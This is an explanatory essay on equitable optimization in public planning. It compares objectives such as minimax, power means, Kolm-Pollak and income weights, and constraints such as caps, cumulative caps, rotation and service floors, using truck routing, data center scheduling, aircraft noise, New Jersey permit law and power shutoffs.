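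The models therefore probably helped move some protection out of neighborhoods that were already burning, but the evidence does not show that they caused the wave of fires. Neither side's figures show how many fires the closings added. To estimate that, a researcher would have to compare neighborhoods that lost a fire company with neighborhoods that did not but had the same earlier trend in fires.

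### Equal times, unequal losses

The objection to the choice of measure applies whatever the size of that effect. Thomson found the same pattern decades later in data on more than 21,000 serious fires from 2002 to 2010. New York closed six companies in 2003 and proposed closing 20 more in 2011, based on response times and the number of calls each company handled. Twenty-one of these 26 companies were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. Counting adjacent areas exaggerates the match, but poverty was clearly higher where there were more serious fires, at 22% in census tracts with more than nine such fires and 14% in the others.

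According to Thomson, a city with money puts fire companies where fires are frequent, which makes response times there short. When the money runs out, those short times make the same neighborhoods look overserved, because response times reflect the earlier spending but not the frequent fires that prompted it.

Thomson recommends that the department first preserve companies where incidents happen, and only then consider where response times are long. Equalizing expected losses would be a more direct goal, but it requires a reliable estimate of how much harm an extra minute does, which the RAND team never had. Analysts can still count the fires that a closing would affect. In New Haven, Swersey and colleagues calculated that closing Engine 9 would raise the citywide average travel time by less than five seconds, a figure they called misleading. Near the firehouse, the first engine would arrive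 about 45 seconds later at about two serious fires a year, on average.

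## Which objectives spread a burden more evenly?

Many formulas for distributing a burden let a planner choose a point between the lowest total and the most even result, as Kenneth Rider's parameter did for New York's fire companies. The formulas differ in how they compare one area's loss with another's.

In the invented city with 900 trucks a day and three neighborhoods, the plan with the lowest total cost sends 600 trucks through Mid and 300 through Hill. That causes $1,800 of health harm a day in Mid, $600 in Hill and none in Low. A plan that spreads the harm evenly sends 150 trucks through Low, 300 through Mid and 450 through Hill, causing $900 of harm a day in each. This raises the total harm from $2,400 to $2,700 a day but halves the harm in Mid, the worst-off neighborhood under the first plan.

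### From the total to the worst-off area

Let b₁ to bₙ be the burdens of n areas with equal populations. The plain sum is

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ

Minimizing total cost counts a dollar of harm the same no matter who bears it or how much they already bear. Total health harm is $300 lower under the cheapest plan than under the even one.

Distributional weights multiply each area's burden by a number, w, that depends on who lives there:

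w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

The weights usually rise as income falls, on the assumption that losing a dollar hurts a poor person more. They don't depend on the size of the burden, so two equally poor neighborhoods get the same weight even if all the truck traffic goes through one of them.

The power mean makes each extra dollar of harm count for more in areas that bear more:

((b₁ᵖ + b₂ᵖ + … + bₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

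At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, so minimizing it is the same as minimizing the sum. As p grows, the heaviest burdens count for more, and the power mean approaches the largest burden. For the cheapest plan, the power mean of health harm is $800 at p = 1 and $1,095 at p = 2. For the even plan it is $900 at every p, so a planner who sets p above about 1.26 will prefer the even plan. The ranking depends only on the ratios between burdens, so doubling every burden never changes which plan ranks first.

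The Kolm-Pollak index, named after two economists, compares burdens by the gaps between them instead:

(1 ÷ κ) × ln((e^(κb₁) + e^(κb₂) + … + e^(κbₙ)) ÷ n)

The number κ (kappa) sets how much the planner dislikes inequality. Suppose the planner chooses κ so that the weight on an extra dollar of harm doubles with every $300 a neighborhood already bears. The cheapest plan then has an index of $1,357, meaning it is as bad as a plan in which every neighborhood bears $1,357. Adding $100 to every neighborhood's burden raises the index by $100.

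Under a minimax objective, the planner chooses the plan that makes the largest burden on any area as small as possible. This requires the least information about how losses compare, because the planner has to know which area is worst off but not how many dollars of harm in one place would offset a dollar in another. The drawback is that no saving elsewhere, however large, can justify one more dollar of harm to the worst-off area.

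A planner can also combine objectives by minimizing the total cost plus μ (mu) times the largest burden. Here μ is how many dollars of extra total cost the planner would accept to reduce the worst-off area's burden by one dollar.

Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, prefer the Kolm-Pollak index to the alternatives. They want a measure that improves whenever some of a burden moves from a worse-off person to a better-off one. Minimax fails this test because it ignores any change that leaves the maximum the same. They also want a ranking that stays the same whether the analyst measures pollution or clean air. The Kolm-Pollak index meets this condition because it depends on the gaps between areas, which are the same either way, but the Atkinson index, which is related to the power mean, does not.

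### The three neighborhoods again

The table shows the solution to the truck problem under each objective. The weighted sum assumes that median income is half the national figure in Low, equal to it in Mid and double it in Hill. The UK government's formula then gives weights of 2.46, 1 and 0.41, which apply to health harm but not to driving costs. The mixed objective uses a μ of 0.5. The last two columns compare each plan with the cheapest one, first counting both driving and health, then counting only driving.

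| What the planner minimizes | Trucks: Low / Mid / Hill | Health harm: Low / Mid / Hill | Extra cost, driving and health | Extra cost, driving only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving cost | 600 / 300 / 0 | $3,600 / $900 / $0 | 7.5% | 0% |
| Driving and health | 0 / 600 / 300 | $0 / $1,800 / $600 | 0% | 14% |
| Driving and income-weighted health | 0 / 300 / 600 | $0 / $900 / $1,200 | 2.5% | 21% |
| Driving and health, plus half the worst harm | 0 / 360 / 540 | $0 / $1,080 / $1,080 | 2% | 20% |
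| Power mean of health harm, p = 2 | 64 / 257 / 579 | $386 / $771 / $1,157 | 3.4% | 20% |
| Kolm-Pollak index of health harm | 94 / 287 / 519 | $562 / $862 / $1,038 | 3.4% | 18% |
| Largest health harm (minimax) | 150 / 300 / 450 | $900 / $900 / $900 | 3.75% | 16% |

Minimax spreads the harm evenly. If one neighborhood bore less harm than the others, moving a few trucks there from the others would lower the maximum, so the maximum is lowest when all three bear equal harm. Each truck does $6 of harm in Low, $3 in Mid and $2 in Hill, so Mid gets twice as many trucks as Low, and Hill gets three times as many as Low.

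Income weights change which neighborhood fills up, but they don't spread the trucks more evenly because the objective is still a sum, and the busiest neighborhood still gets 600 trucks. The weights do make Low less vulnerable to bad data. With them, the data would have to miss 73% of Low's harm before Low got any trucks, compared with a sixth without them. But a weight multiplies the harm the planner recorded, so it does nothing for a harm that was not assigned a monetary value.

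Minimax is less sensitive to an undercount than the sum is, but it is still affected. If the data miss half of Low's harm, minimax sends 257 trucks through Low instead of 150. The software calculates $771 of harm in each neighborhood, but the true harm in Low is $1,543.

The mixed objective gives a better tradeoff here than minimax. Moving a truck from Mid to Hill adds $1 to the total cost and reduces the harm to Mid by $3, so it is worthwhile once μ is above a third. These moves cut the worst harm from $1,800 to $1,080 and raise the total cost by 2%, and Low still gets no trucks. Reducing the worst harm further requires sending trucks through Low, which adds about $1.17 to the total cost for each dollar of reduction. A planner would therefore choose the even plan only if μ were above about 1.17.

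### Why the price depends on what the analyst counts

The price of fairness is the percentage by which a fairer plan raises total cost above that of the cheapest plan. For the minimax plan, it is 3.75% if total cost includes health costs and 16% if it includes only driving costs, though the trucks take the same routes in both cases.

The minimax plan costs $12,450, including $9,750 in driving and $2,700 in health harm. The cheapest plan by that total costs $12,000, so fairness costs $450. If the analyst counts only driving, the cheapest plan sends 600 trucks through Low for $8,400, and fairness seems to cost $1,350. But that plan costs $12,900 with its health harm included, so switching from it to the minimax plan saves $450. For the same switch, the trucking companies could truthfully report a 16% increase in their costs and the health department a 3.5% saving for the city.

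A figure for the price of fairness therefore means little unless the analyst says which costs it includes and which plan it uses as a baseline. When the Environmental Protection Agency stopped assigning dollar values to fine particles and ozone, a spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "not monetizing" does not equal "not considering". That may be true of officials, who can read about an unpriced harm and allow for it, but an optimizer accounts for a harm only if it is included in the objective or constraints.

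### Scheduling data centers

Geographical load balancing lets companies with many data centers send a user's request to any of them. As with the trucks, minimizing the cost fills the cheapest sites first. In *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a fairer objective on a simulated network of ten sites (four in the United States, four in Europe and two in Asia). The workload came from 18 days of server records for BLOOM, a large language model.

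Their mixed objective adds the total energy cost to penalties on the largest carbon footprint and the largest water footprint of any single site. The penalties are $1,500 per ton of carbon dioxide and $60 per cubic meter of water. The researchers chose these numbers to steer the optimizer, not to represent real damage.

A site's footprint over 18 days is known only at the end, but the software has to place requests every hour. The online version keeps a running penalty for each site. When a site's footprint exceeds its current target, the penalty rises and the software sends that site less work. An offline version, which is given all future workloads and prices, computes the best result any scheduler could achieve on this objective.

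| Routing rule | Energy cost per site | Average carbon per site | Worst site's carbon | Worst ÷ average | Worst site's water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest energy | $29,170 | 118.2 tons | 205.1 tons | 1.74 | 2,608 m³ |
| Least total carbon | $47,708 | 90.5 tons | 166.8 tons | 1.84 | 2,672 m³ |
| Nearest site | $47,038 | 111.8 tons | 143.5 tons | 1.28 | 2,091 m³ |
| Equity-aware, online | $37,643 | 105.7 tons | 139.4 tons | 1.32 | 1,928 m³ |
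| Equity-aware, offline | $36,106 | 102.6 tons | 128.8 tons | 1.26 | 1,705 m³ |

Compared with sending each request to the nearest site, minimizing total carbon cut the average footprint by 19% but raised the worst site's by 16%. To minimize the total, the optimizer sent more requests to the sites with the cleanest electricity, and the total did not show the increase elsewhere.

The online equity-aware method emitted less carbon at its worst site than either of those rules. Its energy cost was 29% above the cheapest plan but 20% below nearest-site routing. Its ratio of worst to average was 1.32, compared with 1.28 for nearest-site routing, because the average fell proportionally more than the maximum. A city choosing between the two by this ratio alone would have picked nearest-site routing, which emitted more carbon at both the average site and the worst one.

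The extra cost of fairness in this experiment also depends on the settings. *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI* (Hajiesmaili, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a shorter article, refers to the same simulation and gives the same cost for the cheapest plan, but puts the online method only 16% above it, with a carbon ratio of 1.22. The article normalizes its footprints, so the ratios are not directly comparable, but the costs should be comparable. The gap between 16% and 29% probably reflects a different choice of penalties.

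The experiment measures concentration but not disparity. Li and colleagues do not rank the ten regions by poverty, and their maximum counts a ton of carbon in Denmark the same as a ton in Texas. Their formula allows a heavier penalty in places short of water, but they did not use one in the test. Carbon is also an indirect measure of local harm, since the power plants that supply a site may be far from it.

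In *Health-Informed Computing*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead add the missing harm to the total. For each data center and each moment, they estimate the health damage from generating one more unit of electricity there. The scheduler minimizes the sum of electricity cost, health cost and, if the company wants, a charge for carbon. They tested it on one technology company's 13 US locations, based on its 2023 electricity use, and let each site take up to 1.5 times its actual load.

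| Plan | Electricity cost | Estimated health cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 2023 allocation | $757 million | $393 million |
| Least electricity cost | $715 million | $416 million |
| Least carbon | $766 million | $404 million |
| Least electricity plus health cost | $734 million | $292 million |

Including health costs in scheduling raised the electricity bill by 2.6% above the cheapest plan but cut the estimated health cost by 30%, lowering the combined total by 9%. Minimizing carbon slightly raised the health cost, because the damage from soot, unlike the damage from carbon, depends on who lives downwind. The dollar figures are rough, since the estimates rely on a simplified model of how pollution spreads and the prices used for scheduling include only deaths.

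This objective is still a sum, so minimizing it sends computing work to the sites with the lowest combined cost. The health cost of a unit of electricity is lower where fewer people live downwind, so a small community beside a coal plant could get more pollution while the national total falls. The burden was already uneven in 2023, when Han and colleagues estimate that the worst-affected county's health cost per household from data centers was about seven times the national average. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, whose coal plants supply data centers in Virginia. The rescheduling test's results are totals, so they do not show whether those counties would gain or lose.

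### Objections to minimax

Minimax can require a large cost for a small gain. Suppose a village beside a freight yard bears $1,000 of harm a day, and the only way to lower that to $990 is a detour costing $100,000 a day. Minimax requires the detour as long as nobody else ends up bearing more than $990. A planner using the mixed objective with a μ of 2 would pay at most $20 for the same improvement.

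Horton and colleagues raise a related objection when discussing where to put shops and clinics. Minimizing the longest distance anyone has to travel can give most residents poor service, because the location of one remote household determines where everything goes. Minimizing the average distance instead leaves some people many miles from a shop.

Minimax does not automatically favor the poor either. In the truck example, going from the mixed plan to the even one spares Mid and Hill $180 of harm each and puts $900 on Low, whose residents are older and poorer. This happens because Low had the least harm to begin with, and the objective contains no other information about who lives there. If a planner applies the income weights inside the minimax, Low's share falls from 150 trucks to about 51, and Hill's rises to its limit of 600.

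These are good reasons not to use minimax on its own, but weaker reasons to reject a compromise. The mixed plan achieved four-fifths of the possible reduction in the worst harm for about half the extra cost. Horton and colleagues report something similar for supermarkets. When they minimized the Kolm-Pollak index for the largest US cities, the worst-off residents had much shorter trips than under the plan with the lowest average distance, and the average distance was nearly as short.

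The remaining difficulty used to be computing time. In an earlier comparison that Horton and colleagues cite, a computer had two hours to place 10 facilities among 60 sites, and it could reliably do so for only two of ten fairness measures. The Kolm-Pollak index avoids this problem for facilities because the distance from each home to each site is fixed. The software can calculate the exponential of every distance beforehand and then minimize an ordinary sum of those numbers, which gives the same plan as minimizing the index itself. This let the researchers solve a case for New York City with more than 200 million yes-or-no decisions. The shortcut is less useful for trucks because each area's burden depends on how many trucks the plan sends there.

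Another objection, known as leveling down, is that a planner can make a burden more equal by increasing it where it is low, which helps nobody. This is a serious problem for objectives that measure only inequality. A plan that does $2,000 of harm in every neighborhood has a Gini coefficient of zero, and so does the plan that does $900 in each. Horton and colleagues note that a city where everyone is equally far from a shop can score better on the Gini coefficient than one where the distances vary but are shorter.

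Minimax does not have this fault in the same form, because it would always choose a worst burden of $900 over one of $2,000. Li and colleagues chose it over equalizing footprints for this reason, arguing that equalizing could raise pollution in the better-off regions and give "a false sense of fairness". But minimax can allow needless harm. If a bridge closure forced Mid to bear $1,800 of harm whatever the plan, minimax would rank a plan with no harm in Low equally with one that put $1,800 there. The usual repair is to minimize the worst burden, then the second worst without raising the worst, and so on. Adding even a small weight on the total cost would also rule out most such harm.

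### Income weights in official appraisal

In 2026 the UK government's guidance includes income weights, and the equivalent US guidance has dropped them. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which UK departments must follow for significant public spending, gives the formula

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for household size. A group with half the national median income has a weight of 2.46. Analysts who use weights must show the unweighted result beside the weighted one. They do not have to weight every project, and where the effects on different groups are small, a description is enough. In April 2026, the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2026) announced that the department was updating its own appraisal guidance to match the new edition.

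The exponent makes a large difference. At 1.3, a dollar lost in the poorest fifth of New York's census tracts would count about 6.2 times as much as a dollar lost in the richest fifth. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for the same quantity when it compares present and future costs, and that value would lower the ratio to 4.1. It also cites a study that estimated 1.5, which would raise the ratio to 8.3.

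Weights can also count income twice. If people's willingness to pay for an hour saved is proportional to their income, using one value for everybody's time gives the same result as weighting each person's own value with an exponent of 1. US transport guidance already uses one national value for local travel time and another for deaths, so adding weights would adjust for income again. The weighted truck plan has the same problem if the planner priced illness at a national rate. Weights are better suited to money losses, such as higher bills, fares or rents.

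In the United States, a 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analyzing regulations, encouraged agencies to consider such weights. The revision applied to rules proposed from March 1, 2024 onward, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order issued on January 31, directed the budget director to revoke the revision, and the office reinstated the 2003 version in February.

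Cordes, a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft, gives the main objections to weighting in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). A weighted total combines whether a rule creates more value than it costs with whether the right people gain, so a reader cannot tell which one produced the answer. Cordes considers the assumption that a dollar means less to a richer person more a subjective judgment than an empirical result, especially when comparing different people. Agencies also have to work out who really pays, since a factory may pass the cost of a rule on to its workers or customers. Cordes would prefer that agencies report gains and losses by group separately and leave the weighing to elected officials.

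The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), by contrast, defends weights as a way to remove a bias against low-income people. An unweighted total gives every dollar a weight of one, so it is not neutral either. Britain's rule of showing both weighted and unweighted results addresses much of Cordes's first objection, and he accepts it as a minimum.

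Reporting effects on each group separately works well for a regulation that officials decide on once. It works less well for routing or scheduling software, which makes thousands of choices a day that nobody reviews individually. Whoever sets up the software has to build a judgment about how to weigh the groups into the objective or constraints beforehand, and leaving out the weights is also a judgment.

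Income weights may not help elderly neighborhoods as much as poor ones. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that every method of estimating such weights needs strong assumptions, so officials have to choose them by judgment. He adds that at the same income, the weights are likely to be smaller for older people, partly because they have fewer years left. A planner who followed that reasoning would give less weight to a dollar lost by an 80-year-old than to one lost by an equally poor 40-year-old. The UK formula uses only income, so it neither lowers the weight for age nor raises it for frailty. An objective gives an older neighborhood extra protection only if the planner's estimate of harm includes the greater damage that the same exhaust, or the same wait at a crossing, does to its residents.

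## Which constraints protect neighborhoods that already bear the most?

Most optimization objectives allow any burden on one neighborhood if the savings elsewhere are large enough. A constraint prevents that tradeoff, but only for the places and harms it covers, and planners can write constraints that no plan can meet.

Planners can choose from five main constraint designs. In the table, x is the burden a plan puts on an area, e is the burden the area already has from other sources, and s is the service the area receives.

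| Design | Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | x ≤ C in every area | Treats a street that already has heavy traffic like a quiet one |
| Cumulative cap | e + x ≤ C in every area | Needs a record of existing burdens, and has no solution if e is above C anywhere |
| No vulnerable area worse off | x ≤ present burden in each vulnerable area | Keeps an unfair starting point and can push burdens next door |
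| Service floor | s ≥ F in every area | Has no solution when supply is too short |
| Rotation | Areas take turns, so that x averages out over a period | Equal turns do more damage where people are frailer |

### A cap of 400 trucks

In the invented city, the cheapest plan sends 600 trucks a day through Mid and 300 through Hill, at a total cost of $12,000. If the city allows no more than 400 trucks a day through any neighborhood, Mid and Hill take 400 each and Low takes the remaining 100. The total cost rises 2.5%, to $12,300.

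The extra $300 a day protects against bad data. If the data miss half of Low's harm, the uncapped optimizer sends 600 trucks through Low, and the true total is $12,900. The capped optimizer uses the same data but can send only 400 trucks through Low, so it sends 400 through Mid and 100 through Hill, and the true total is $12,600. The cap therefore costs $300 a day when the data are right and saves $300 a day when they miss half of Low's harm. In both cases, it cuts the harm in the worst-hit neighborhood by a third, from $1,800 to $1,200 with good data and from $3,600 to $2,400 with bad data.

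The cap works because it limits the number of trucks, which a roadside sensor can count without any information about residents' health. A cap on estimated harm looks better targeted, but it can allow too many trucks if the data understate the harm. With accurate data, a limit of $1,200 per neighborhood allows 200 trucks through Low, 400 through Mid and 600 through Hill, and the cheapest plan under it costs only $12,200. If the data miss half of Low's harm, the same limit allows 400 trucks through Low, and the software reports $1,200 of harm there when the true figure is $2,400.

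Optimizers also calculate each cap's shadow price, which is how much money loosening the cap by one unit would save. Under the cap of 400, letting one more truck through Mid would take one out of Low and save $2. Errors in the data distort these prices. With half of Low's harm missing from the data, the software reports that letting another truck into Low would save $2, when it would actually cost $1.

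### What an area already bears

A cap on one plan's trucks doesn't count traffic from other sources. Suppose a port and a warehouse already send 350 trucks a day through Low, while Mid has 100 trucks from outside the plan and Hill has 50. A cumulative cap of 500 trucks a day in each neighborhood would leave room for 150 more in Low, 400 in Mid and 450 in Hill. The table compares this cap with the other designs. The result for the no-worse-off rule is based on the assumption that the city now sends 200 of its 900 trucks through Low, and the totals cover only those 900.

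| Constraint | Full data: Low / Mid / Hill | True total | Half of Low's harm missing: Low / Mid / Hill | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 600 / 300 | $12,000 | 600 / 300 / 0 | $12,900 |
| Cap of 400 | 100 / 400 / 400 | $12,300 | 400 / 400 / 100 | $12,600 |
| Cumulative cap of 500 | 50 / 400 / 450 | $12,250 | 150 / 400 / 350 | $12,350 |
| Low no worse off than now | 0 / 600 / 300 | $12,000 | 200 / 600 / 100 | $12,200 |
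| Rotation with equal turns | 300 / 300 / 300 on average | $12,600 | 300 / 300 / 300 on average | $12,600 |

The cumulative cap limits Low to 150 trucks even when the health data are badly wrong, because Low's 350 other trucks leave little room under the cap. But this depends on accurate traffic records. If they include only 100 of those 350 trucks, Low appears to have room for 400, and the cumulative cap protects it no better than the plain cap. If Low already had 550 other trucks, no plan could comply, not even one that sent it no new trucks. The usual fix is to bar any addition to an area that is over the limit, which stops its burden from growing but doesn't reduce it.

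The no-worse-off rule seems to reduce overall efficiency the least here, but how well it protects a neighborhood depends on the traffic already there. If the city already sent 600 trucks through Low, the rule would permit 600. In the Bay Area simulation, San Jose's disadvantaged tracts already had more than their share of the city's driving before anyone optimized routes. A rule that used that pattern as its baseline would allow the excess to continue.

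Extending the rule to every neighborhood doesn't work either. With 900 trucks to place, one neighborhood can get fewer only if another gets more, so a rule that protects all three from an increase allows only the present plan, and no plan would satisfy it if the number of trucks grew.

The data error does not affect rotation, because rotation ignores costs. Each neighborhood takes 600 trucks one day, 300 another and none on the third. But Low's residents are more easily harmed, so they still bear an average of $1,800 of harm a day, compared with $900 in Mid and $600 in Hill.

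### Flight paths over Phoenix

Aircraft noise in the United States became more concentrated when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved flights to satellite guidance. Planes that follow satellite waypoints fly nearly the same line every time, while planes that controllers steer by radio scatter more widely. Fewer people therefore hear planes, but those under the narrower corridor hear almost all of them.

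Whether spreading the flights out would help depends on how a regulator counts the harm. Average noise is measured on a logarithmic scale, so quadrupling the number of similar flights adds 6 decibels. Suppose one corridor exposes 2,000 people to 68 decibels. Splitting its flights among four equally populated corridors would expose 8,000 people to 62 decibels. If the regulator counts people above 65 decibels, the count falls from 2,000 to zero. But if the single corridor had started at 75 decibels, the split would expose 8,000 people to 69 decibels, and the count would rise from 2,000 to 8,000.

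In September 2014 the FAA changed the routes at Phoenix's main airport. According to *City of Phoenix, Arizona v. Michael P. Huerta and Federal Aviation Administration* (2017), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, the agency had historically sent planes over industrial and farm land. One new route increased air traffic over historic neighborhoods and parks by 300%, the fourfold rise in the example. In the next two weeks the airport received more noise complaints than in the previous year.

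The FAA had modeled the change beforehand and predicted noise increases in two areas. The increases were large enough to be "potentially controversial" but not "significant" under its criteria, so it skipped further environmental review. In effect, the agency had a no-worse-off rule with a tolerance, and that tolerance allowed a change that provoked hundreds of comments at a public meeting.

The city proposed returning to the old routes while keeping satellite guidance. It estimated that this would cost airlines $700,000 more a year in fuel and eliminate a 69% increase in the number of residents exposed to higher noise. The city claimed that the new routes exposed 40,000 more people to noise loud enough to disrupt speech. If these are the same people as in the 69% increase, sparing each of them would cost about $17.50 a year. These figures come from one litigant, but based on them, the corridor's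 location seems to have mattered more than its width.

The court ruled for the city in August 2017. It found that the FAA had consulted only low-level city employees and had kept the public uninformed. It held that the approval was arbitrary and violated preservation and environmental laws. The ruling concerned procedure and set no limit on noise. An amending order, also titled *City of Phoenix, Arizona v. Michael P. Huerta and Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), limited the ruling's effect to departure routes. Under the plan in an FAA memorandum (2018), western departures would return roughly to their earlier paths, and the agency would then develop new satellite procedures.

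Congress listed noise reduction among the goals of the satellite program, but the statute requires the FAA only to consider it "to the greatest extent practicable". In a Southern California case described by the D.C. Circuit (2018), residents argued that this wording required the agency to bring noise below its earlier level, a much stricter rule than the text appears to set.

Rotation is practical where an airport has a second flight path to use. London's Heathrow has two parallel runways. When planes land from the east, it switches the landing runway at 3 p.m., so people under each approach get a predictable half day of relief. Rotation would not help a neighborhood that lies under both paths.

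The Phoenix ruling does not give the incomes or ages of the people under the new route, so it is evidence that the burden was concentrated, but not that it fell disproportionately on poor or elderly people.

### New Jersey's cumulative test

New Jersey wrote a cumulative constraint into law in 2020. According to *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules* (Antzoulis, 2026), the statute was the first to set up a formal state environmental justice program. It covers eight categories of facility, including landfills, scrap yards and major sources of air pollution, in places the law calls overburdened communities. A census block group qualifies if at least 35% of households have low incomes, at least 40% of residents are minority or belong to a state-recognized tribe, or at least 40% of households have limited English. Age is not one of the tests, so a block group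 made up mostly of frail retirees qualifies only if it meets one of these three.

An applicant must assess the burdens on the community, write an impact statement and hold a public hearing there. The state's Department of Environmental Protection then decides whether a new facility would cause or contribute to cumulative burdens higher than those in other communities. If it would, the department must deny the permit unless the facility serves a compelling public interest. The limit is therefore relative to other communities' burdens, and where a community already exceeds it, the same rule applies to any new facility that would add to its burdens.

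This protects neighborhoods well against new facilities but much less against existing ones. When an existing facility wants to expand or renew a major air permit, the department can impose conditions but cannot refuse. In the first table's notation, the law controls x much better than e. The law also applies only to permits for listed facilities, so a routing program could send hundreds more trucks past the same homes without triggering it.

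For example, Lowenstein Sandler's *Environmental Justice Is Here to Stay in New Jersey at Least* reports that the department spent four years reviewing a permit change for the Passaic Valley Sewerage Commission, which treats wastewater in Newark. The department approved the change with 11 special conditions, including a compliance report twice a year. It presumably could not refuse because the plant already existed.

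The rules implementing the law took effect in April 2023, and scrap recyclers and a labor-employer group challenged them. A state appeals court unanimously upheld the rules on January 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Environmental Justice Rules Survive Industry Challenge* (2026). The state Supreme Court agreed in July to review four parts of them, and the rules remain in force during the review.

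Two of the four disputes concern how strict the rules should be. The rules treat a business that has operated for decades without a required approval as new, so it can be denied approval. Recyclers argue that such a business should count as existing, and the department answers that a facility that operated unlawfully should not get the gentler treatment. The rules also require some large polluters to install the most effective controls available, without the usual exception for cost. Opponents say that only the legislature can set such a standard. If opponents win both disputes, more of the burden that old facilities already place on their neighbors will remain.

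### Sharing power shutoffs

In dangerous fire weather, utilities switch off power lines to keep them from starting wildfires. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) cites documented unequal effects of these shutoffs on medically vulnerable people and low-income households. The outages can also recur in the same places. *System and sub-system energy resilience during public safety power shutoffs* (2024) compared two California utilities and found that one cut power to most of its circuits often, with smaller effects each time, while the other rarely cut the same circuit again but affected far more customers or hours each time.

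Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, start from the fact that many combinations of power lines can be switched off to reduce fire risk by about the same amount, but they leave different towns without power. They simulated ten days of high fire risk in June 2021 on a 73-node test network set in the southwestern United States. For each day, the software first chose which lines to switch off without a fairness rule, then solved the problem again with one, allowing fire risk to rise by at most 5%.

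The software keeps a running tally of each area's outages, in which each day counts 90% as much as the day after it. An area that lost 100 units of power yesterday and 100 the day before has a tally of 190. One fairness rule multiplies each new cut by the area's tally, adds up the results across areas, and penalizes the total. The software therefore tends to cut areas that have lost less power recently, which rotates outages without a fixed timetable.

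Without a fairness rule, the utility cut 13.7% of demand over the ten days. With the tally rule, it cut 14.7%, about 7% more, but spread the cuts much more evenly. With a rule that minimized the gap between the areas that lost the most and the least power, it cut 43.7%. Kody and colleagues suspect that the software narrowed the gap by switching off customers it could have served. They also gave this rule much more weight relative to total outage than they gave the tally rule, and it worked better with less weight, so the figures are not an equal comparison of the two rules.

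Strict turn-taking can also be expensive. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (Maqsood, Zhang and Corzine, 2018) simulated a month of planned blackouts across 30 zones. Cutting power to each zone for an hour in turn cost customers 465,640 units, 29% more than the 360,210 under an optimized schedule. The optimized schedule gave factories fewer but longer outages, because restarting machines is costly, and gave homes shorter ones. The simulation used invented costs, with the highest cost per hour in commercial zones, so part of the saving came from sending more of the outages to other zones.

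The paper also describes real schedules in Lahore, Pakistan, where daily power cuts ranged from two to six hours depending on the group. The utility's published timetable sorts areas by "AT&C losses", the industry's term for electricity lost to poor wiring, theft and unpaid bills. Such a rule could easily give the poorest areas the longest blackouts, although the paper does not test this.

A service floor guarantees each area a minimum level of service rather than an equal share. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani et al., 2026) simulated repairs after a storm breaks six lines in a small network. The lowest-cost repair order left one area dark for 17 of 24 hours. A minimax order, which minimizes the worst-off area's loss, cut this to 10 hours but raised the total cost by 52%, mostly because other places lost more power. Repair time also limits how high a floor can be set. An area that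 is dark for 10 hours can get at most 14/24 (58%) of the power it needs that day, however the utility shares power afterwards. Since no repair order could shorten the outage below 10 hours, none could have met a 60% floor.

Protecting everyone's service can also block help for the most vulnerable. Mao and colleagues multiplied the hours of service each location lost by its vulnerability score, from 1 to 5, and tried to reduce the highest result. One version of their plan had to give every location at least 75% of the service it would get under a plan meant to spread service evenly.

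| Extra cost allowed above the cheapest plan | Worst weighted loss without the 75% rule | Worst weighted loss with the 75% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65 | 70 |
| 40% | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 45 | 70 |
| No limit | 30 | 30 |

With a limited budget, the rule prevented the software from helping the worst-off location, and raising the budget by up to 50% made no difference. The two aims stopped conflicting only when the budget was unlimited. The vulnerability scores are random numbers, so the test shows that such a conflict can occur but not how often.

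### A 40% share for disadvantaged areas

The Biden administration's Justice40 goal was for 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to reach disadvantaged communities. Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2024) tested that idea as a constraint in *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*. They simulated five days of power shutoffs on a synthetic version of the Texas grid, with $1 billion to bury the riskiest lines at $7 million a mile. The case is hypothetical because Texas utilities had not historically used such shutoffs. The ranges in the table come from two federal indices of disadvantage.

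| Rule for burying lines | Demand cut, all residents | Demand cut, Indigenous residents |
|---|---|---|
| No lines buried | 1.22% | 2.52% |
| Lowest total outage | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| 40% of spending to disadvantaged tracts | 0.35–0.37% | 1.07–1.18% |
| 40% of the cut in outages to disadvantaged tracts | 0.37–0.45% | 0.88–1.41% |
| Minimax across racial and ethnic groups | 0.49% | 0.75% |
| Minimax and a 40% floor | 0.41–0.53% | 0.75–0.79% |

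In three of the four versions, the 40% floor alone made outages worse for Indigenous residents, the group that lost the most power. They make up less than 5% of the population even in the tracts where they are most numerous, and neither index tended to mark those tracts as disadvantaged. Money also went to lines that were expensive to bury or served few people.

A plan can also meet a floor on disadvantaged tracts' share of benefits by reducing benefits elsewhere. Suppose a plan prevents 100 hours of outage, 30 of them in disadvantaged tracts. A planner could raise that share to 40% by preventing more outages there, or by preventing only 45 hours elsewhere instead of 70. The second option reaches 40% (30 of 75) with no additional benefit to disadvantaged tracts. A floor on the amount of service in each area would not allow this.

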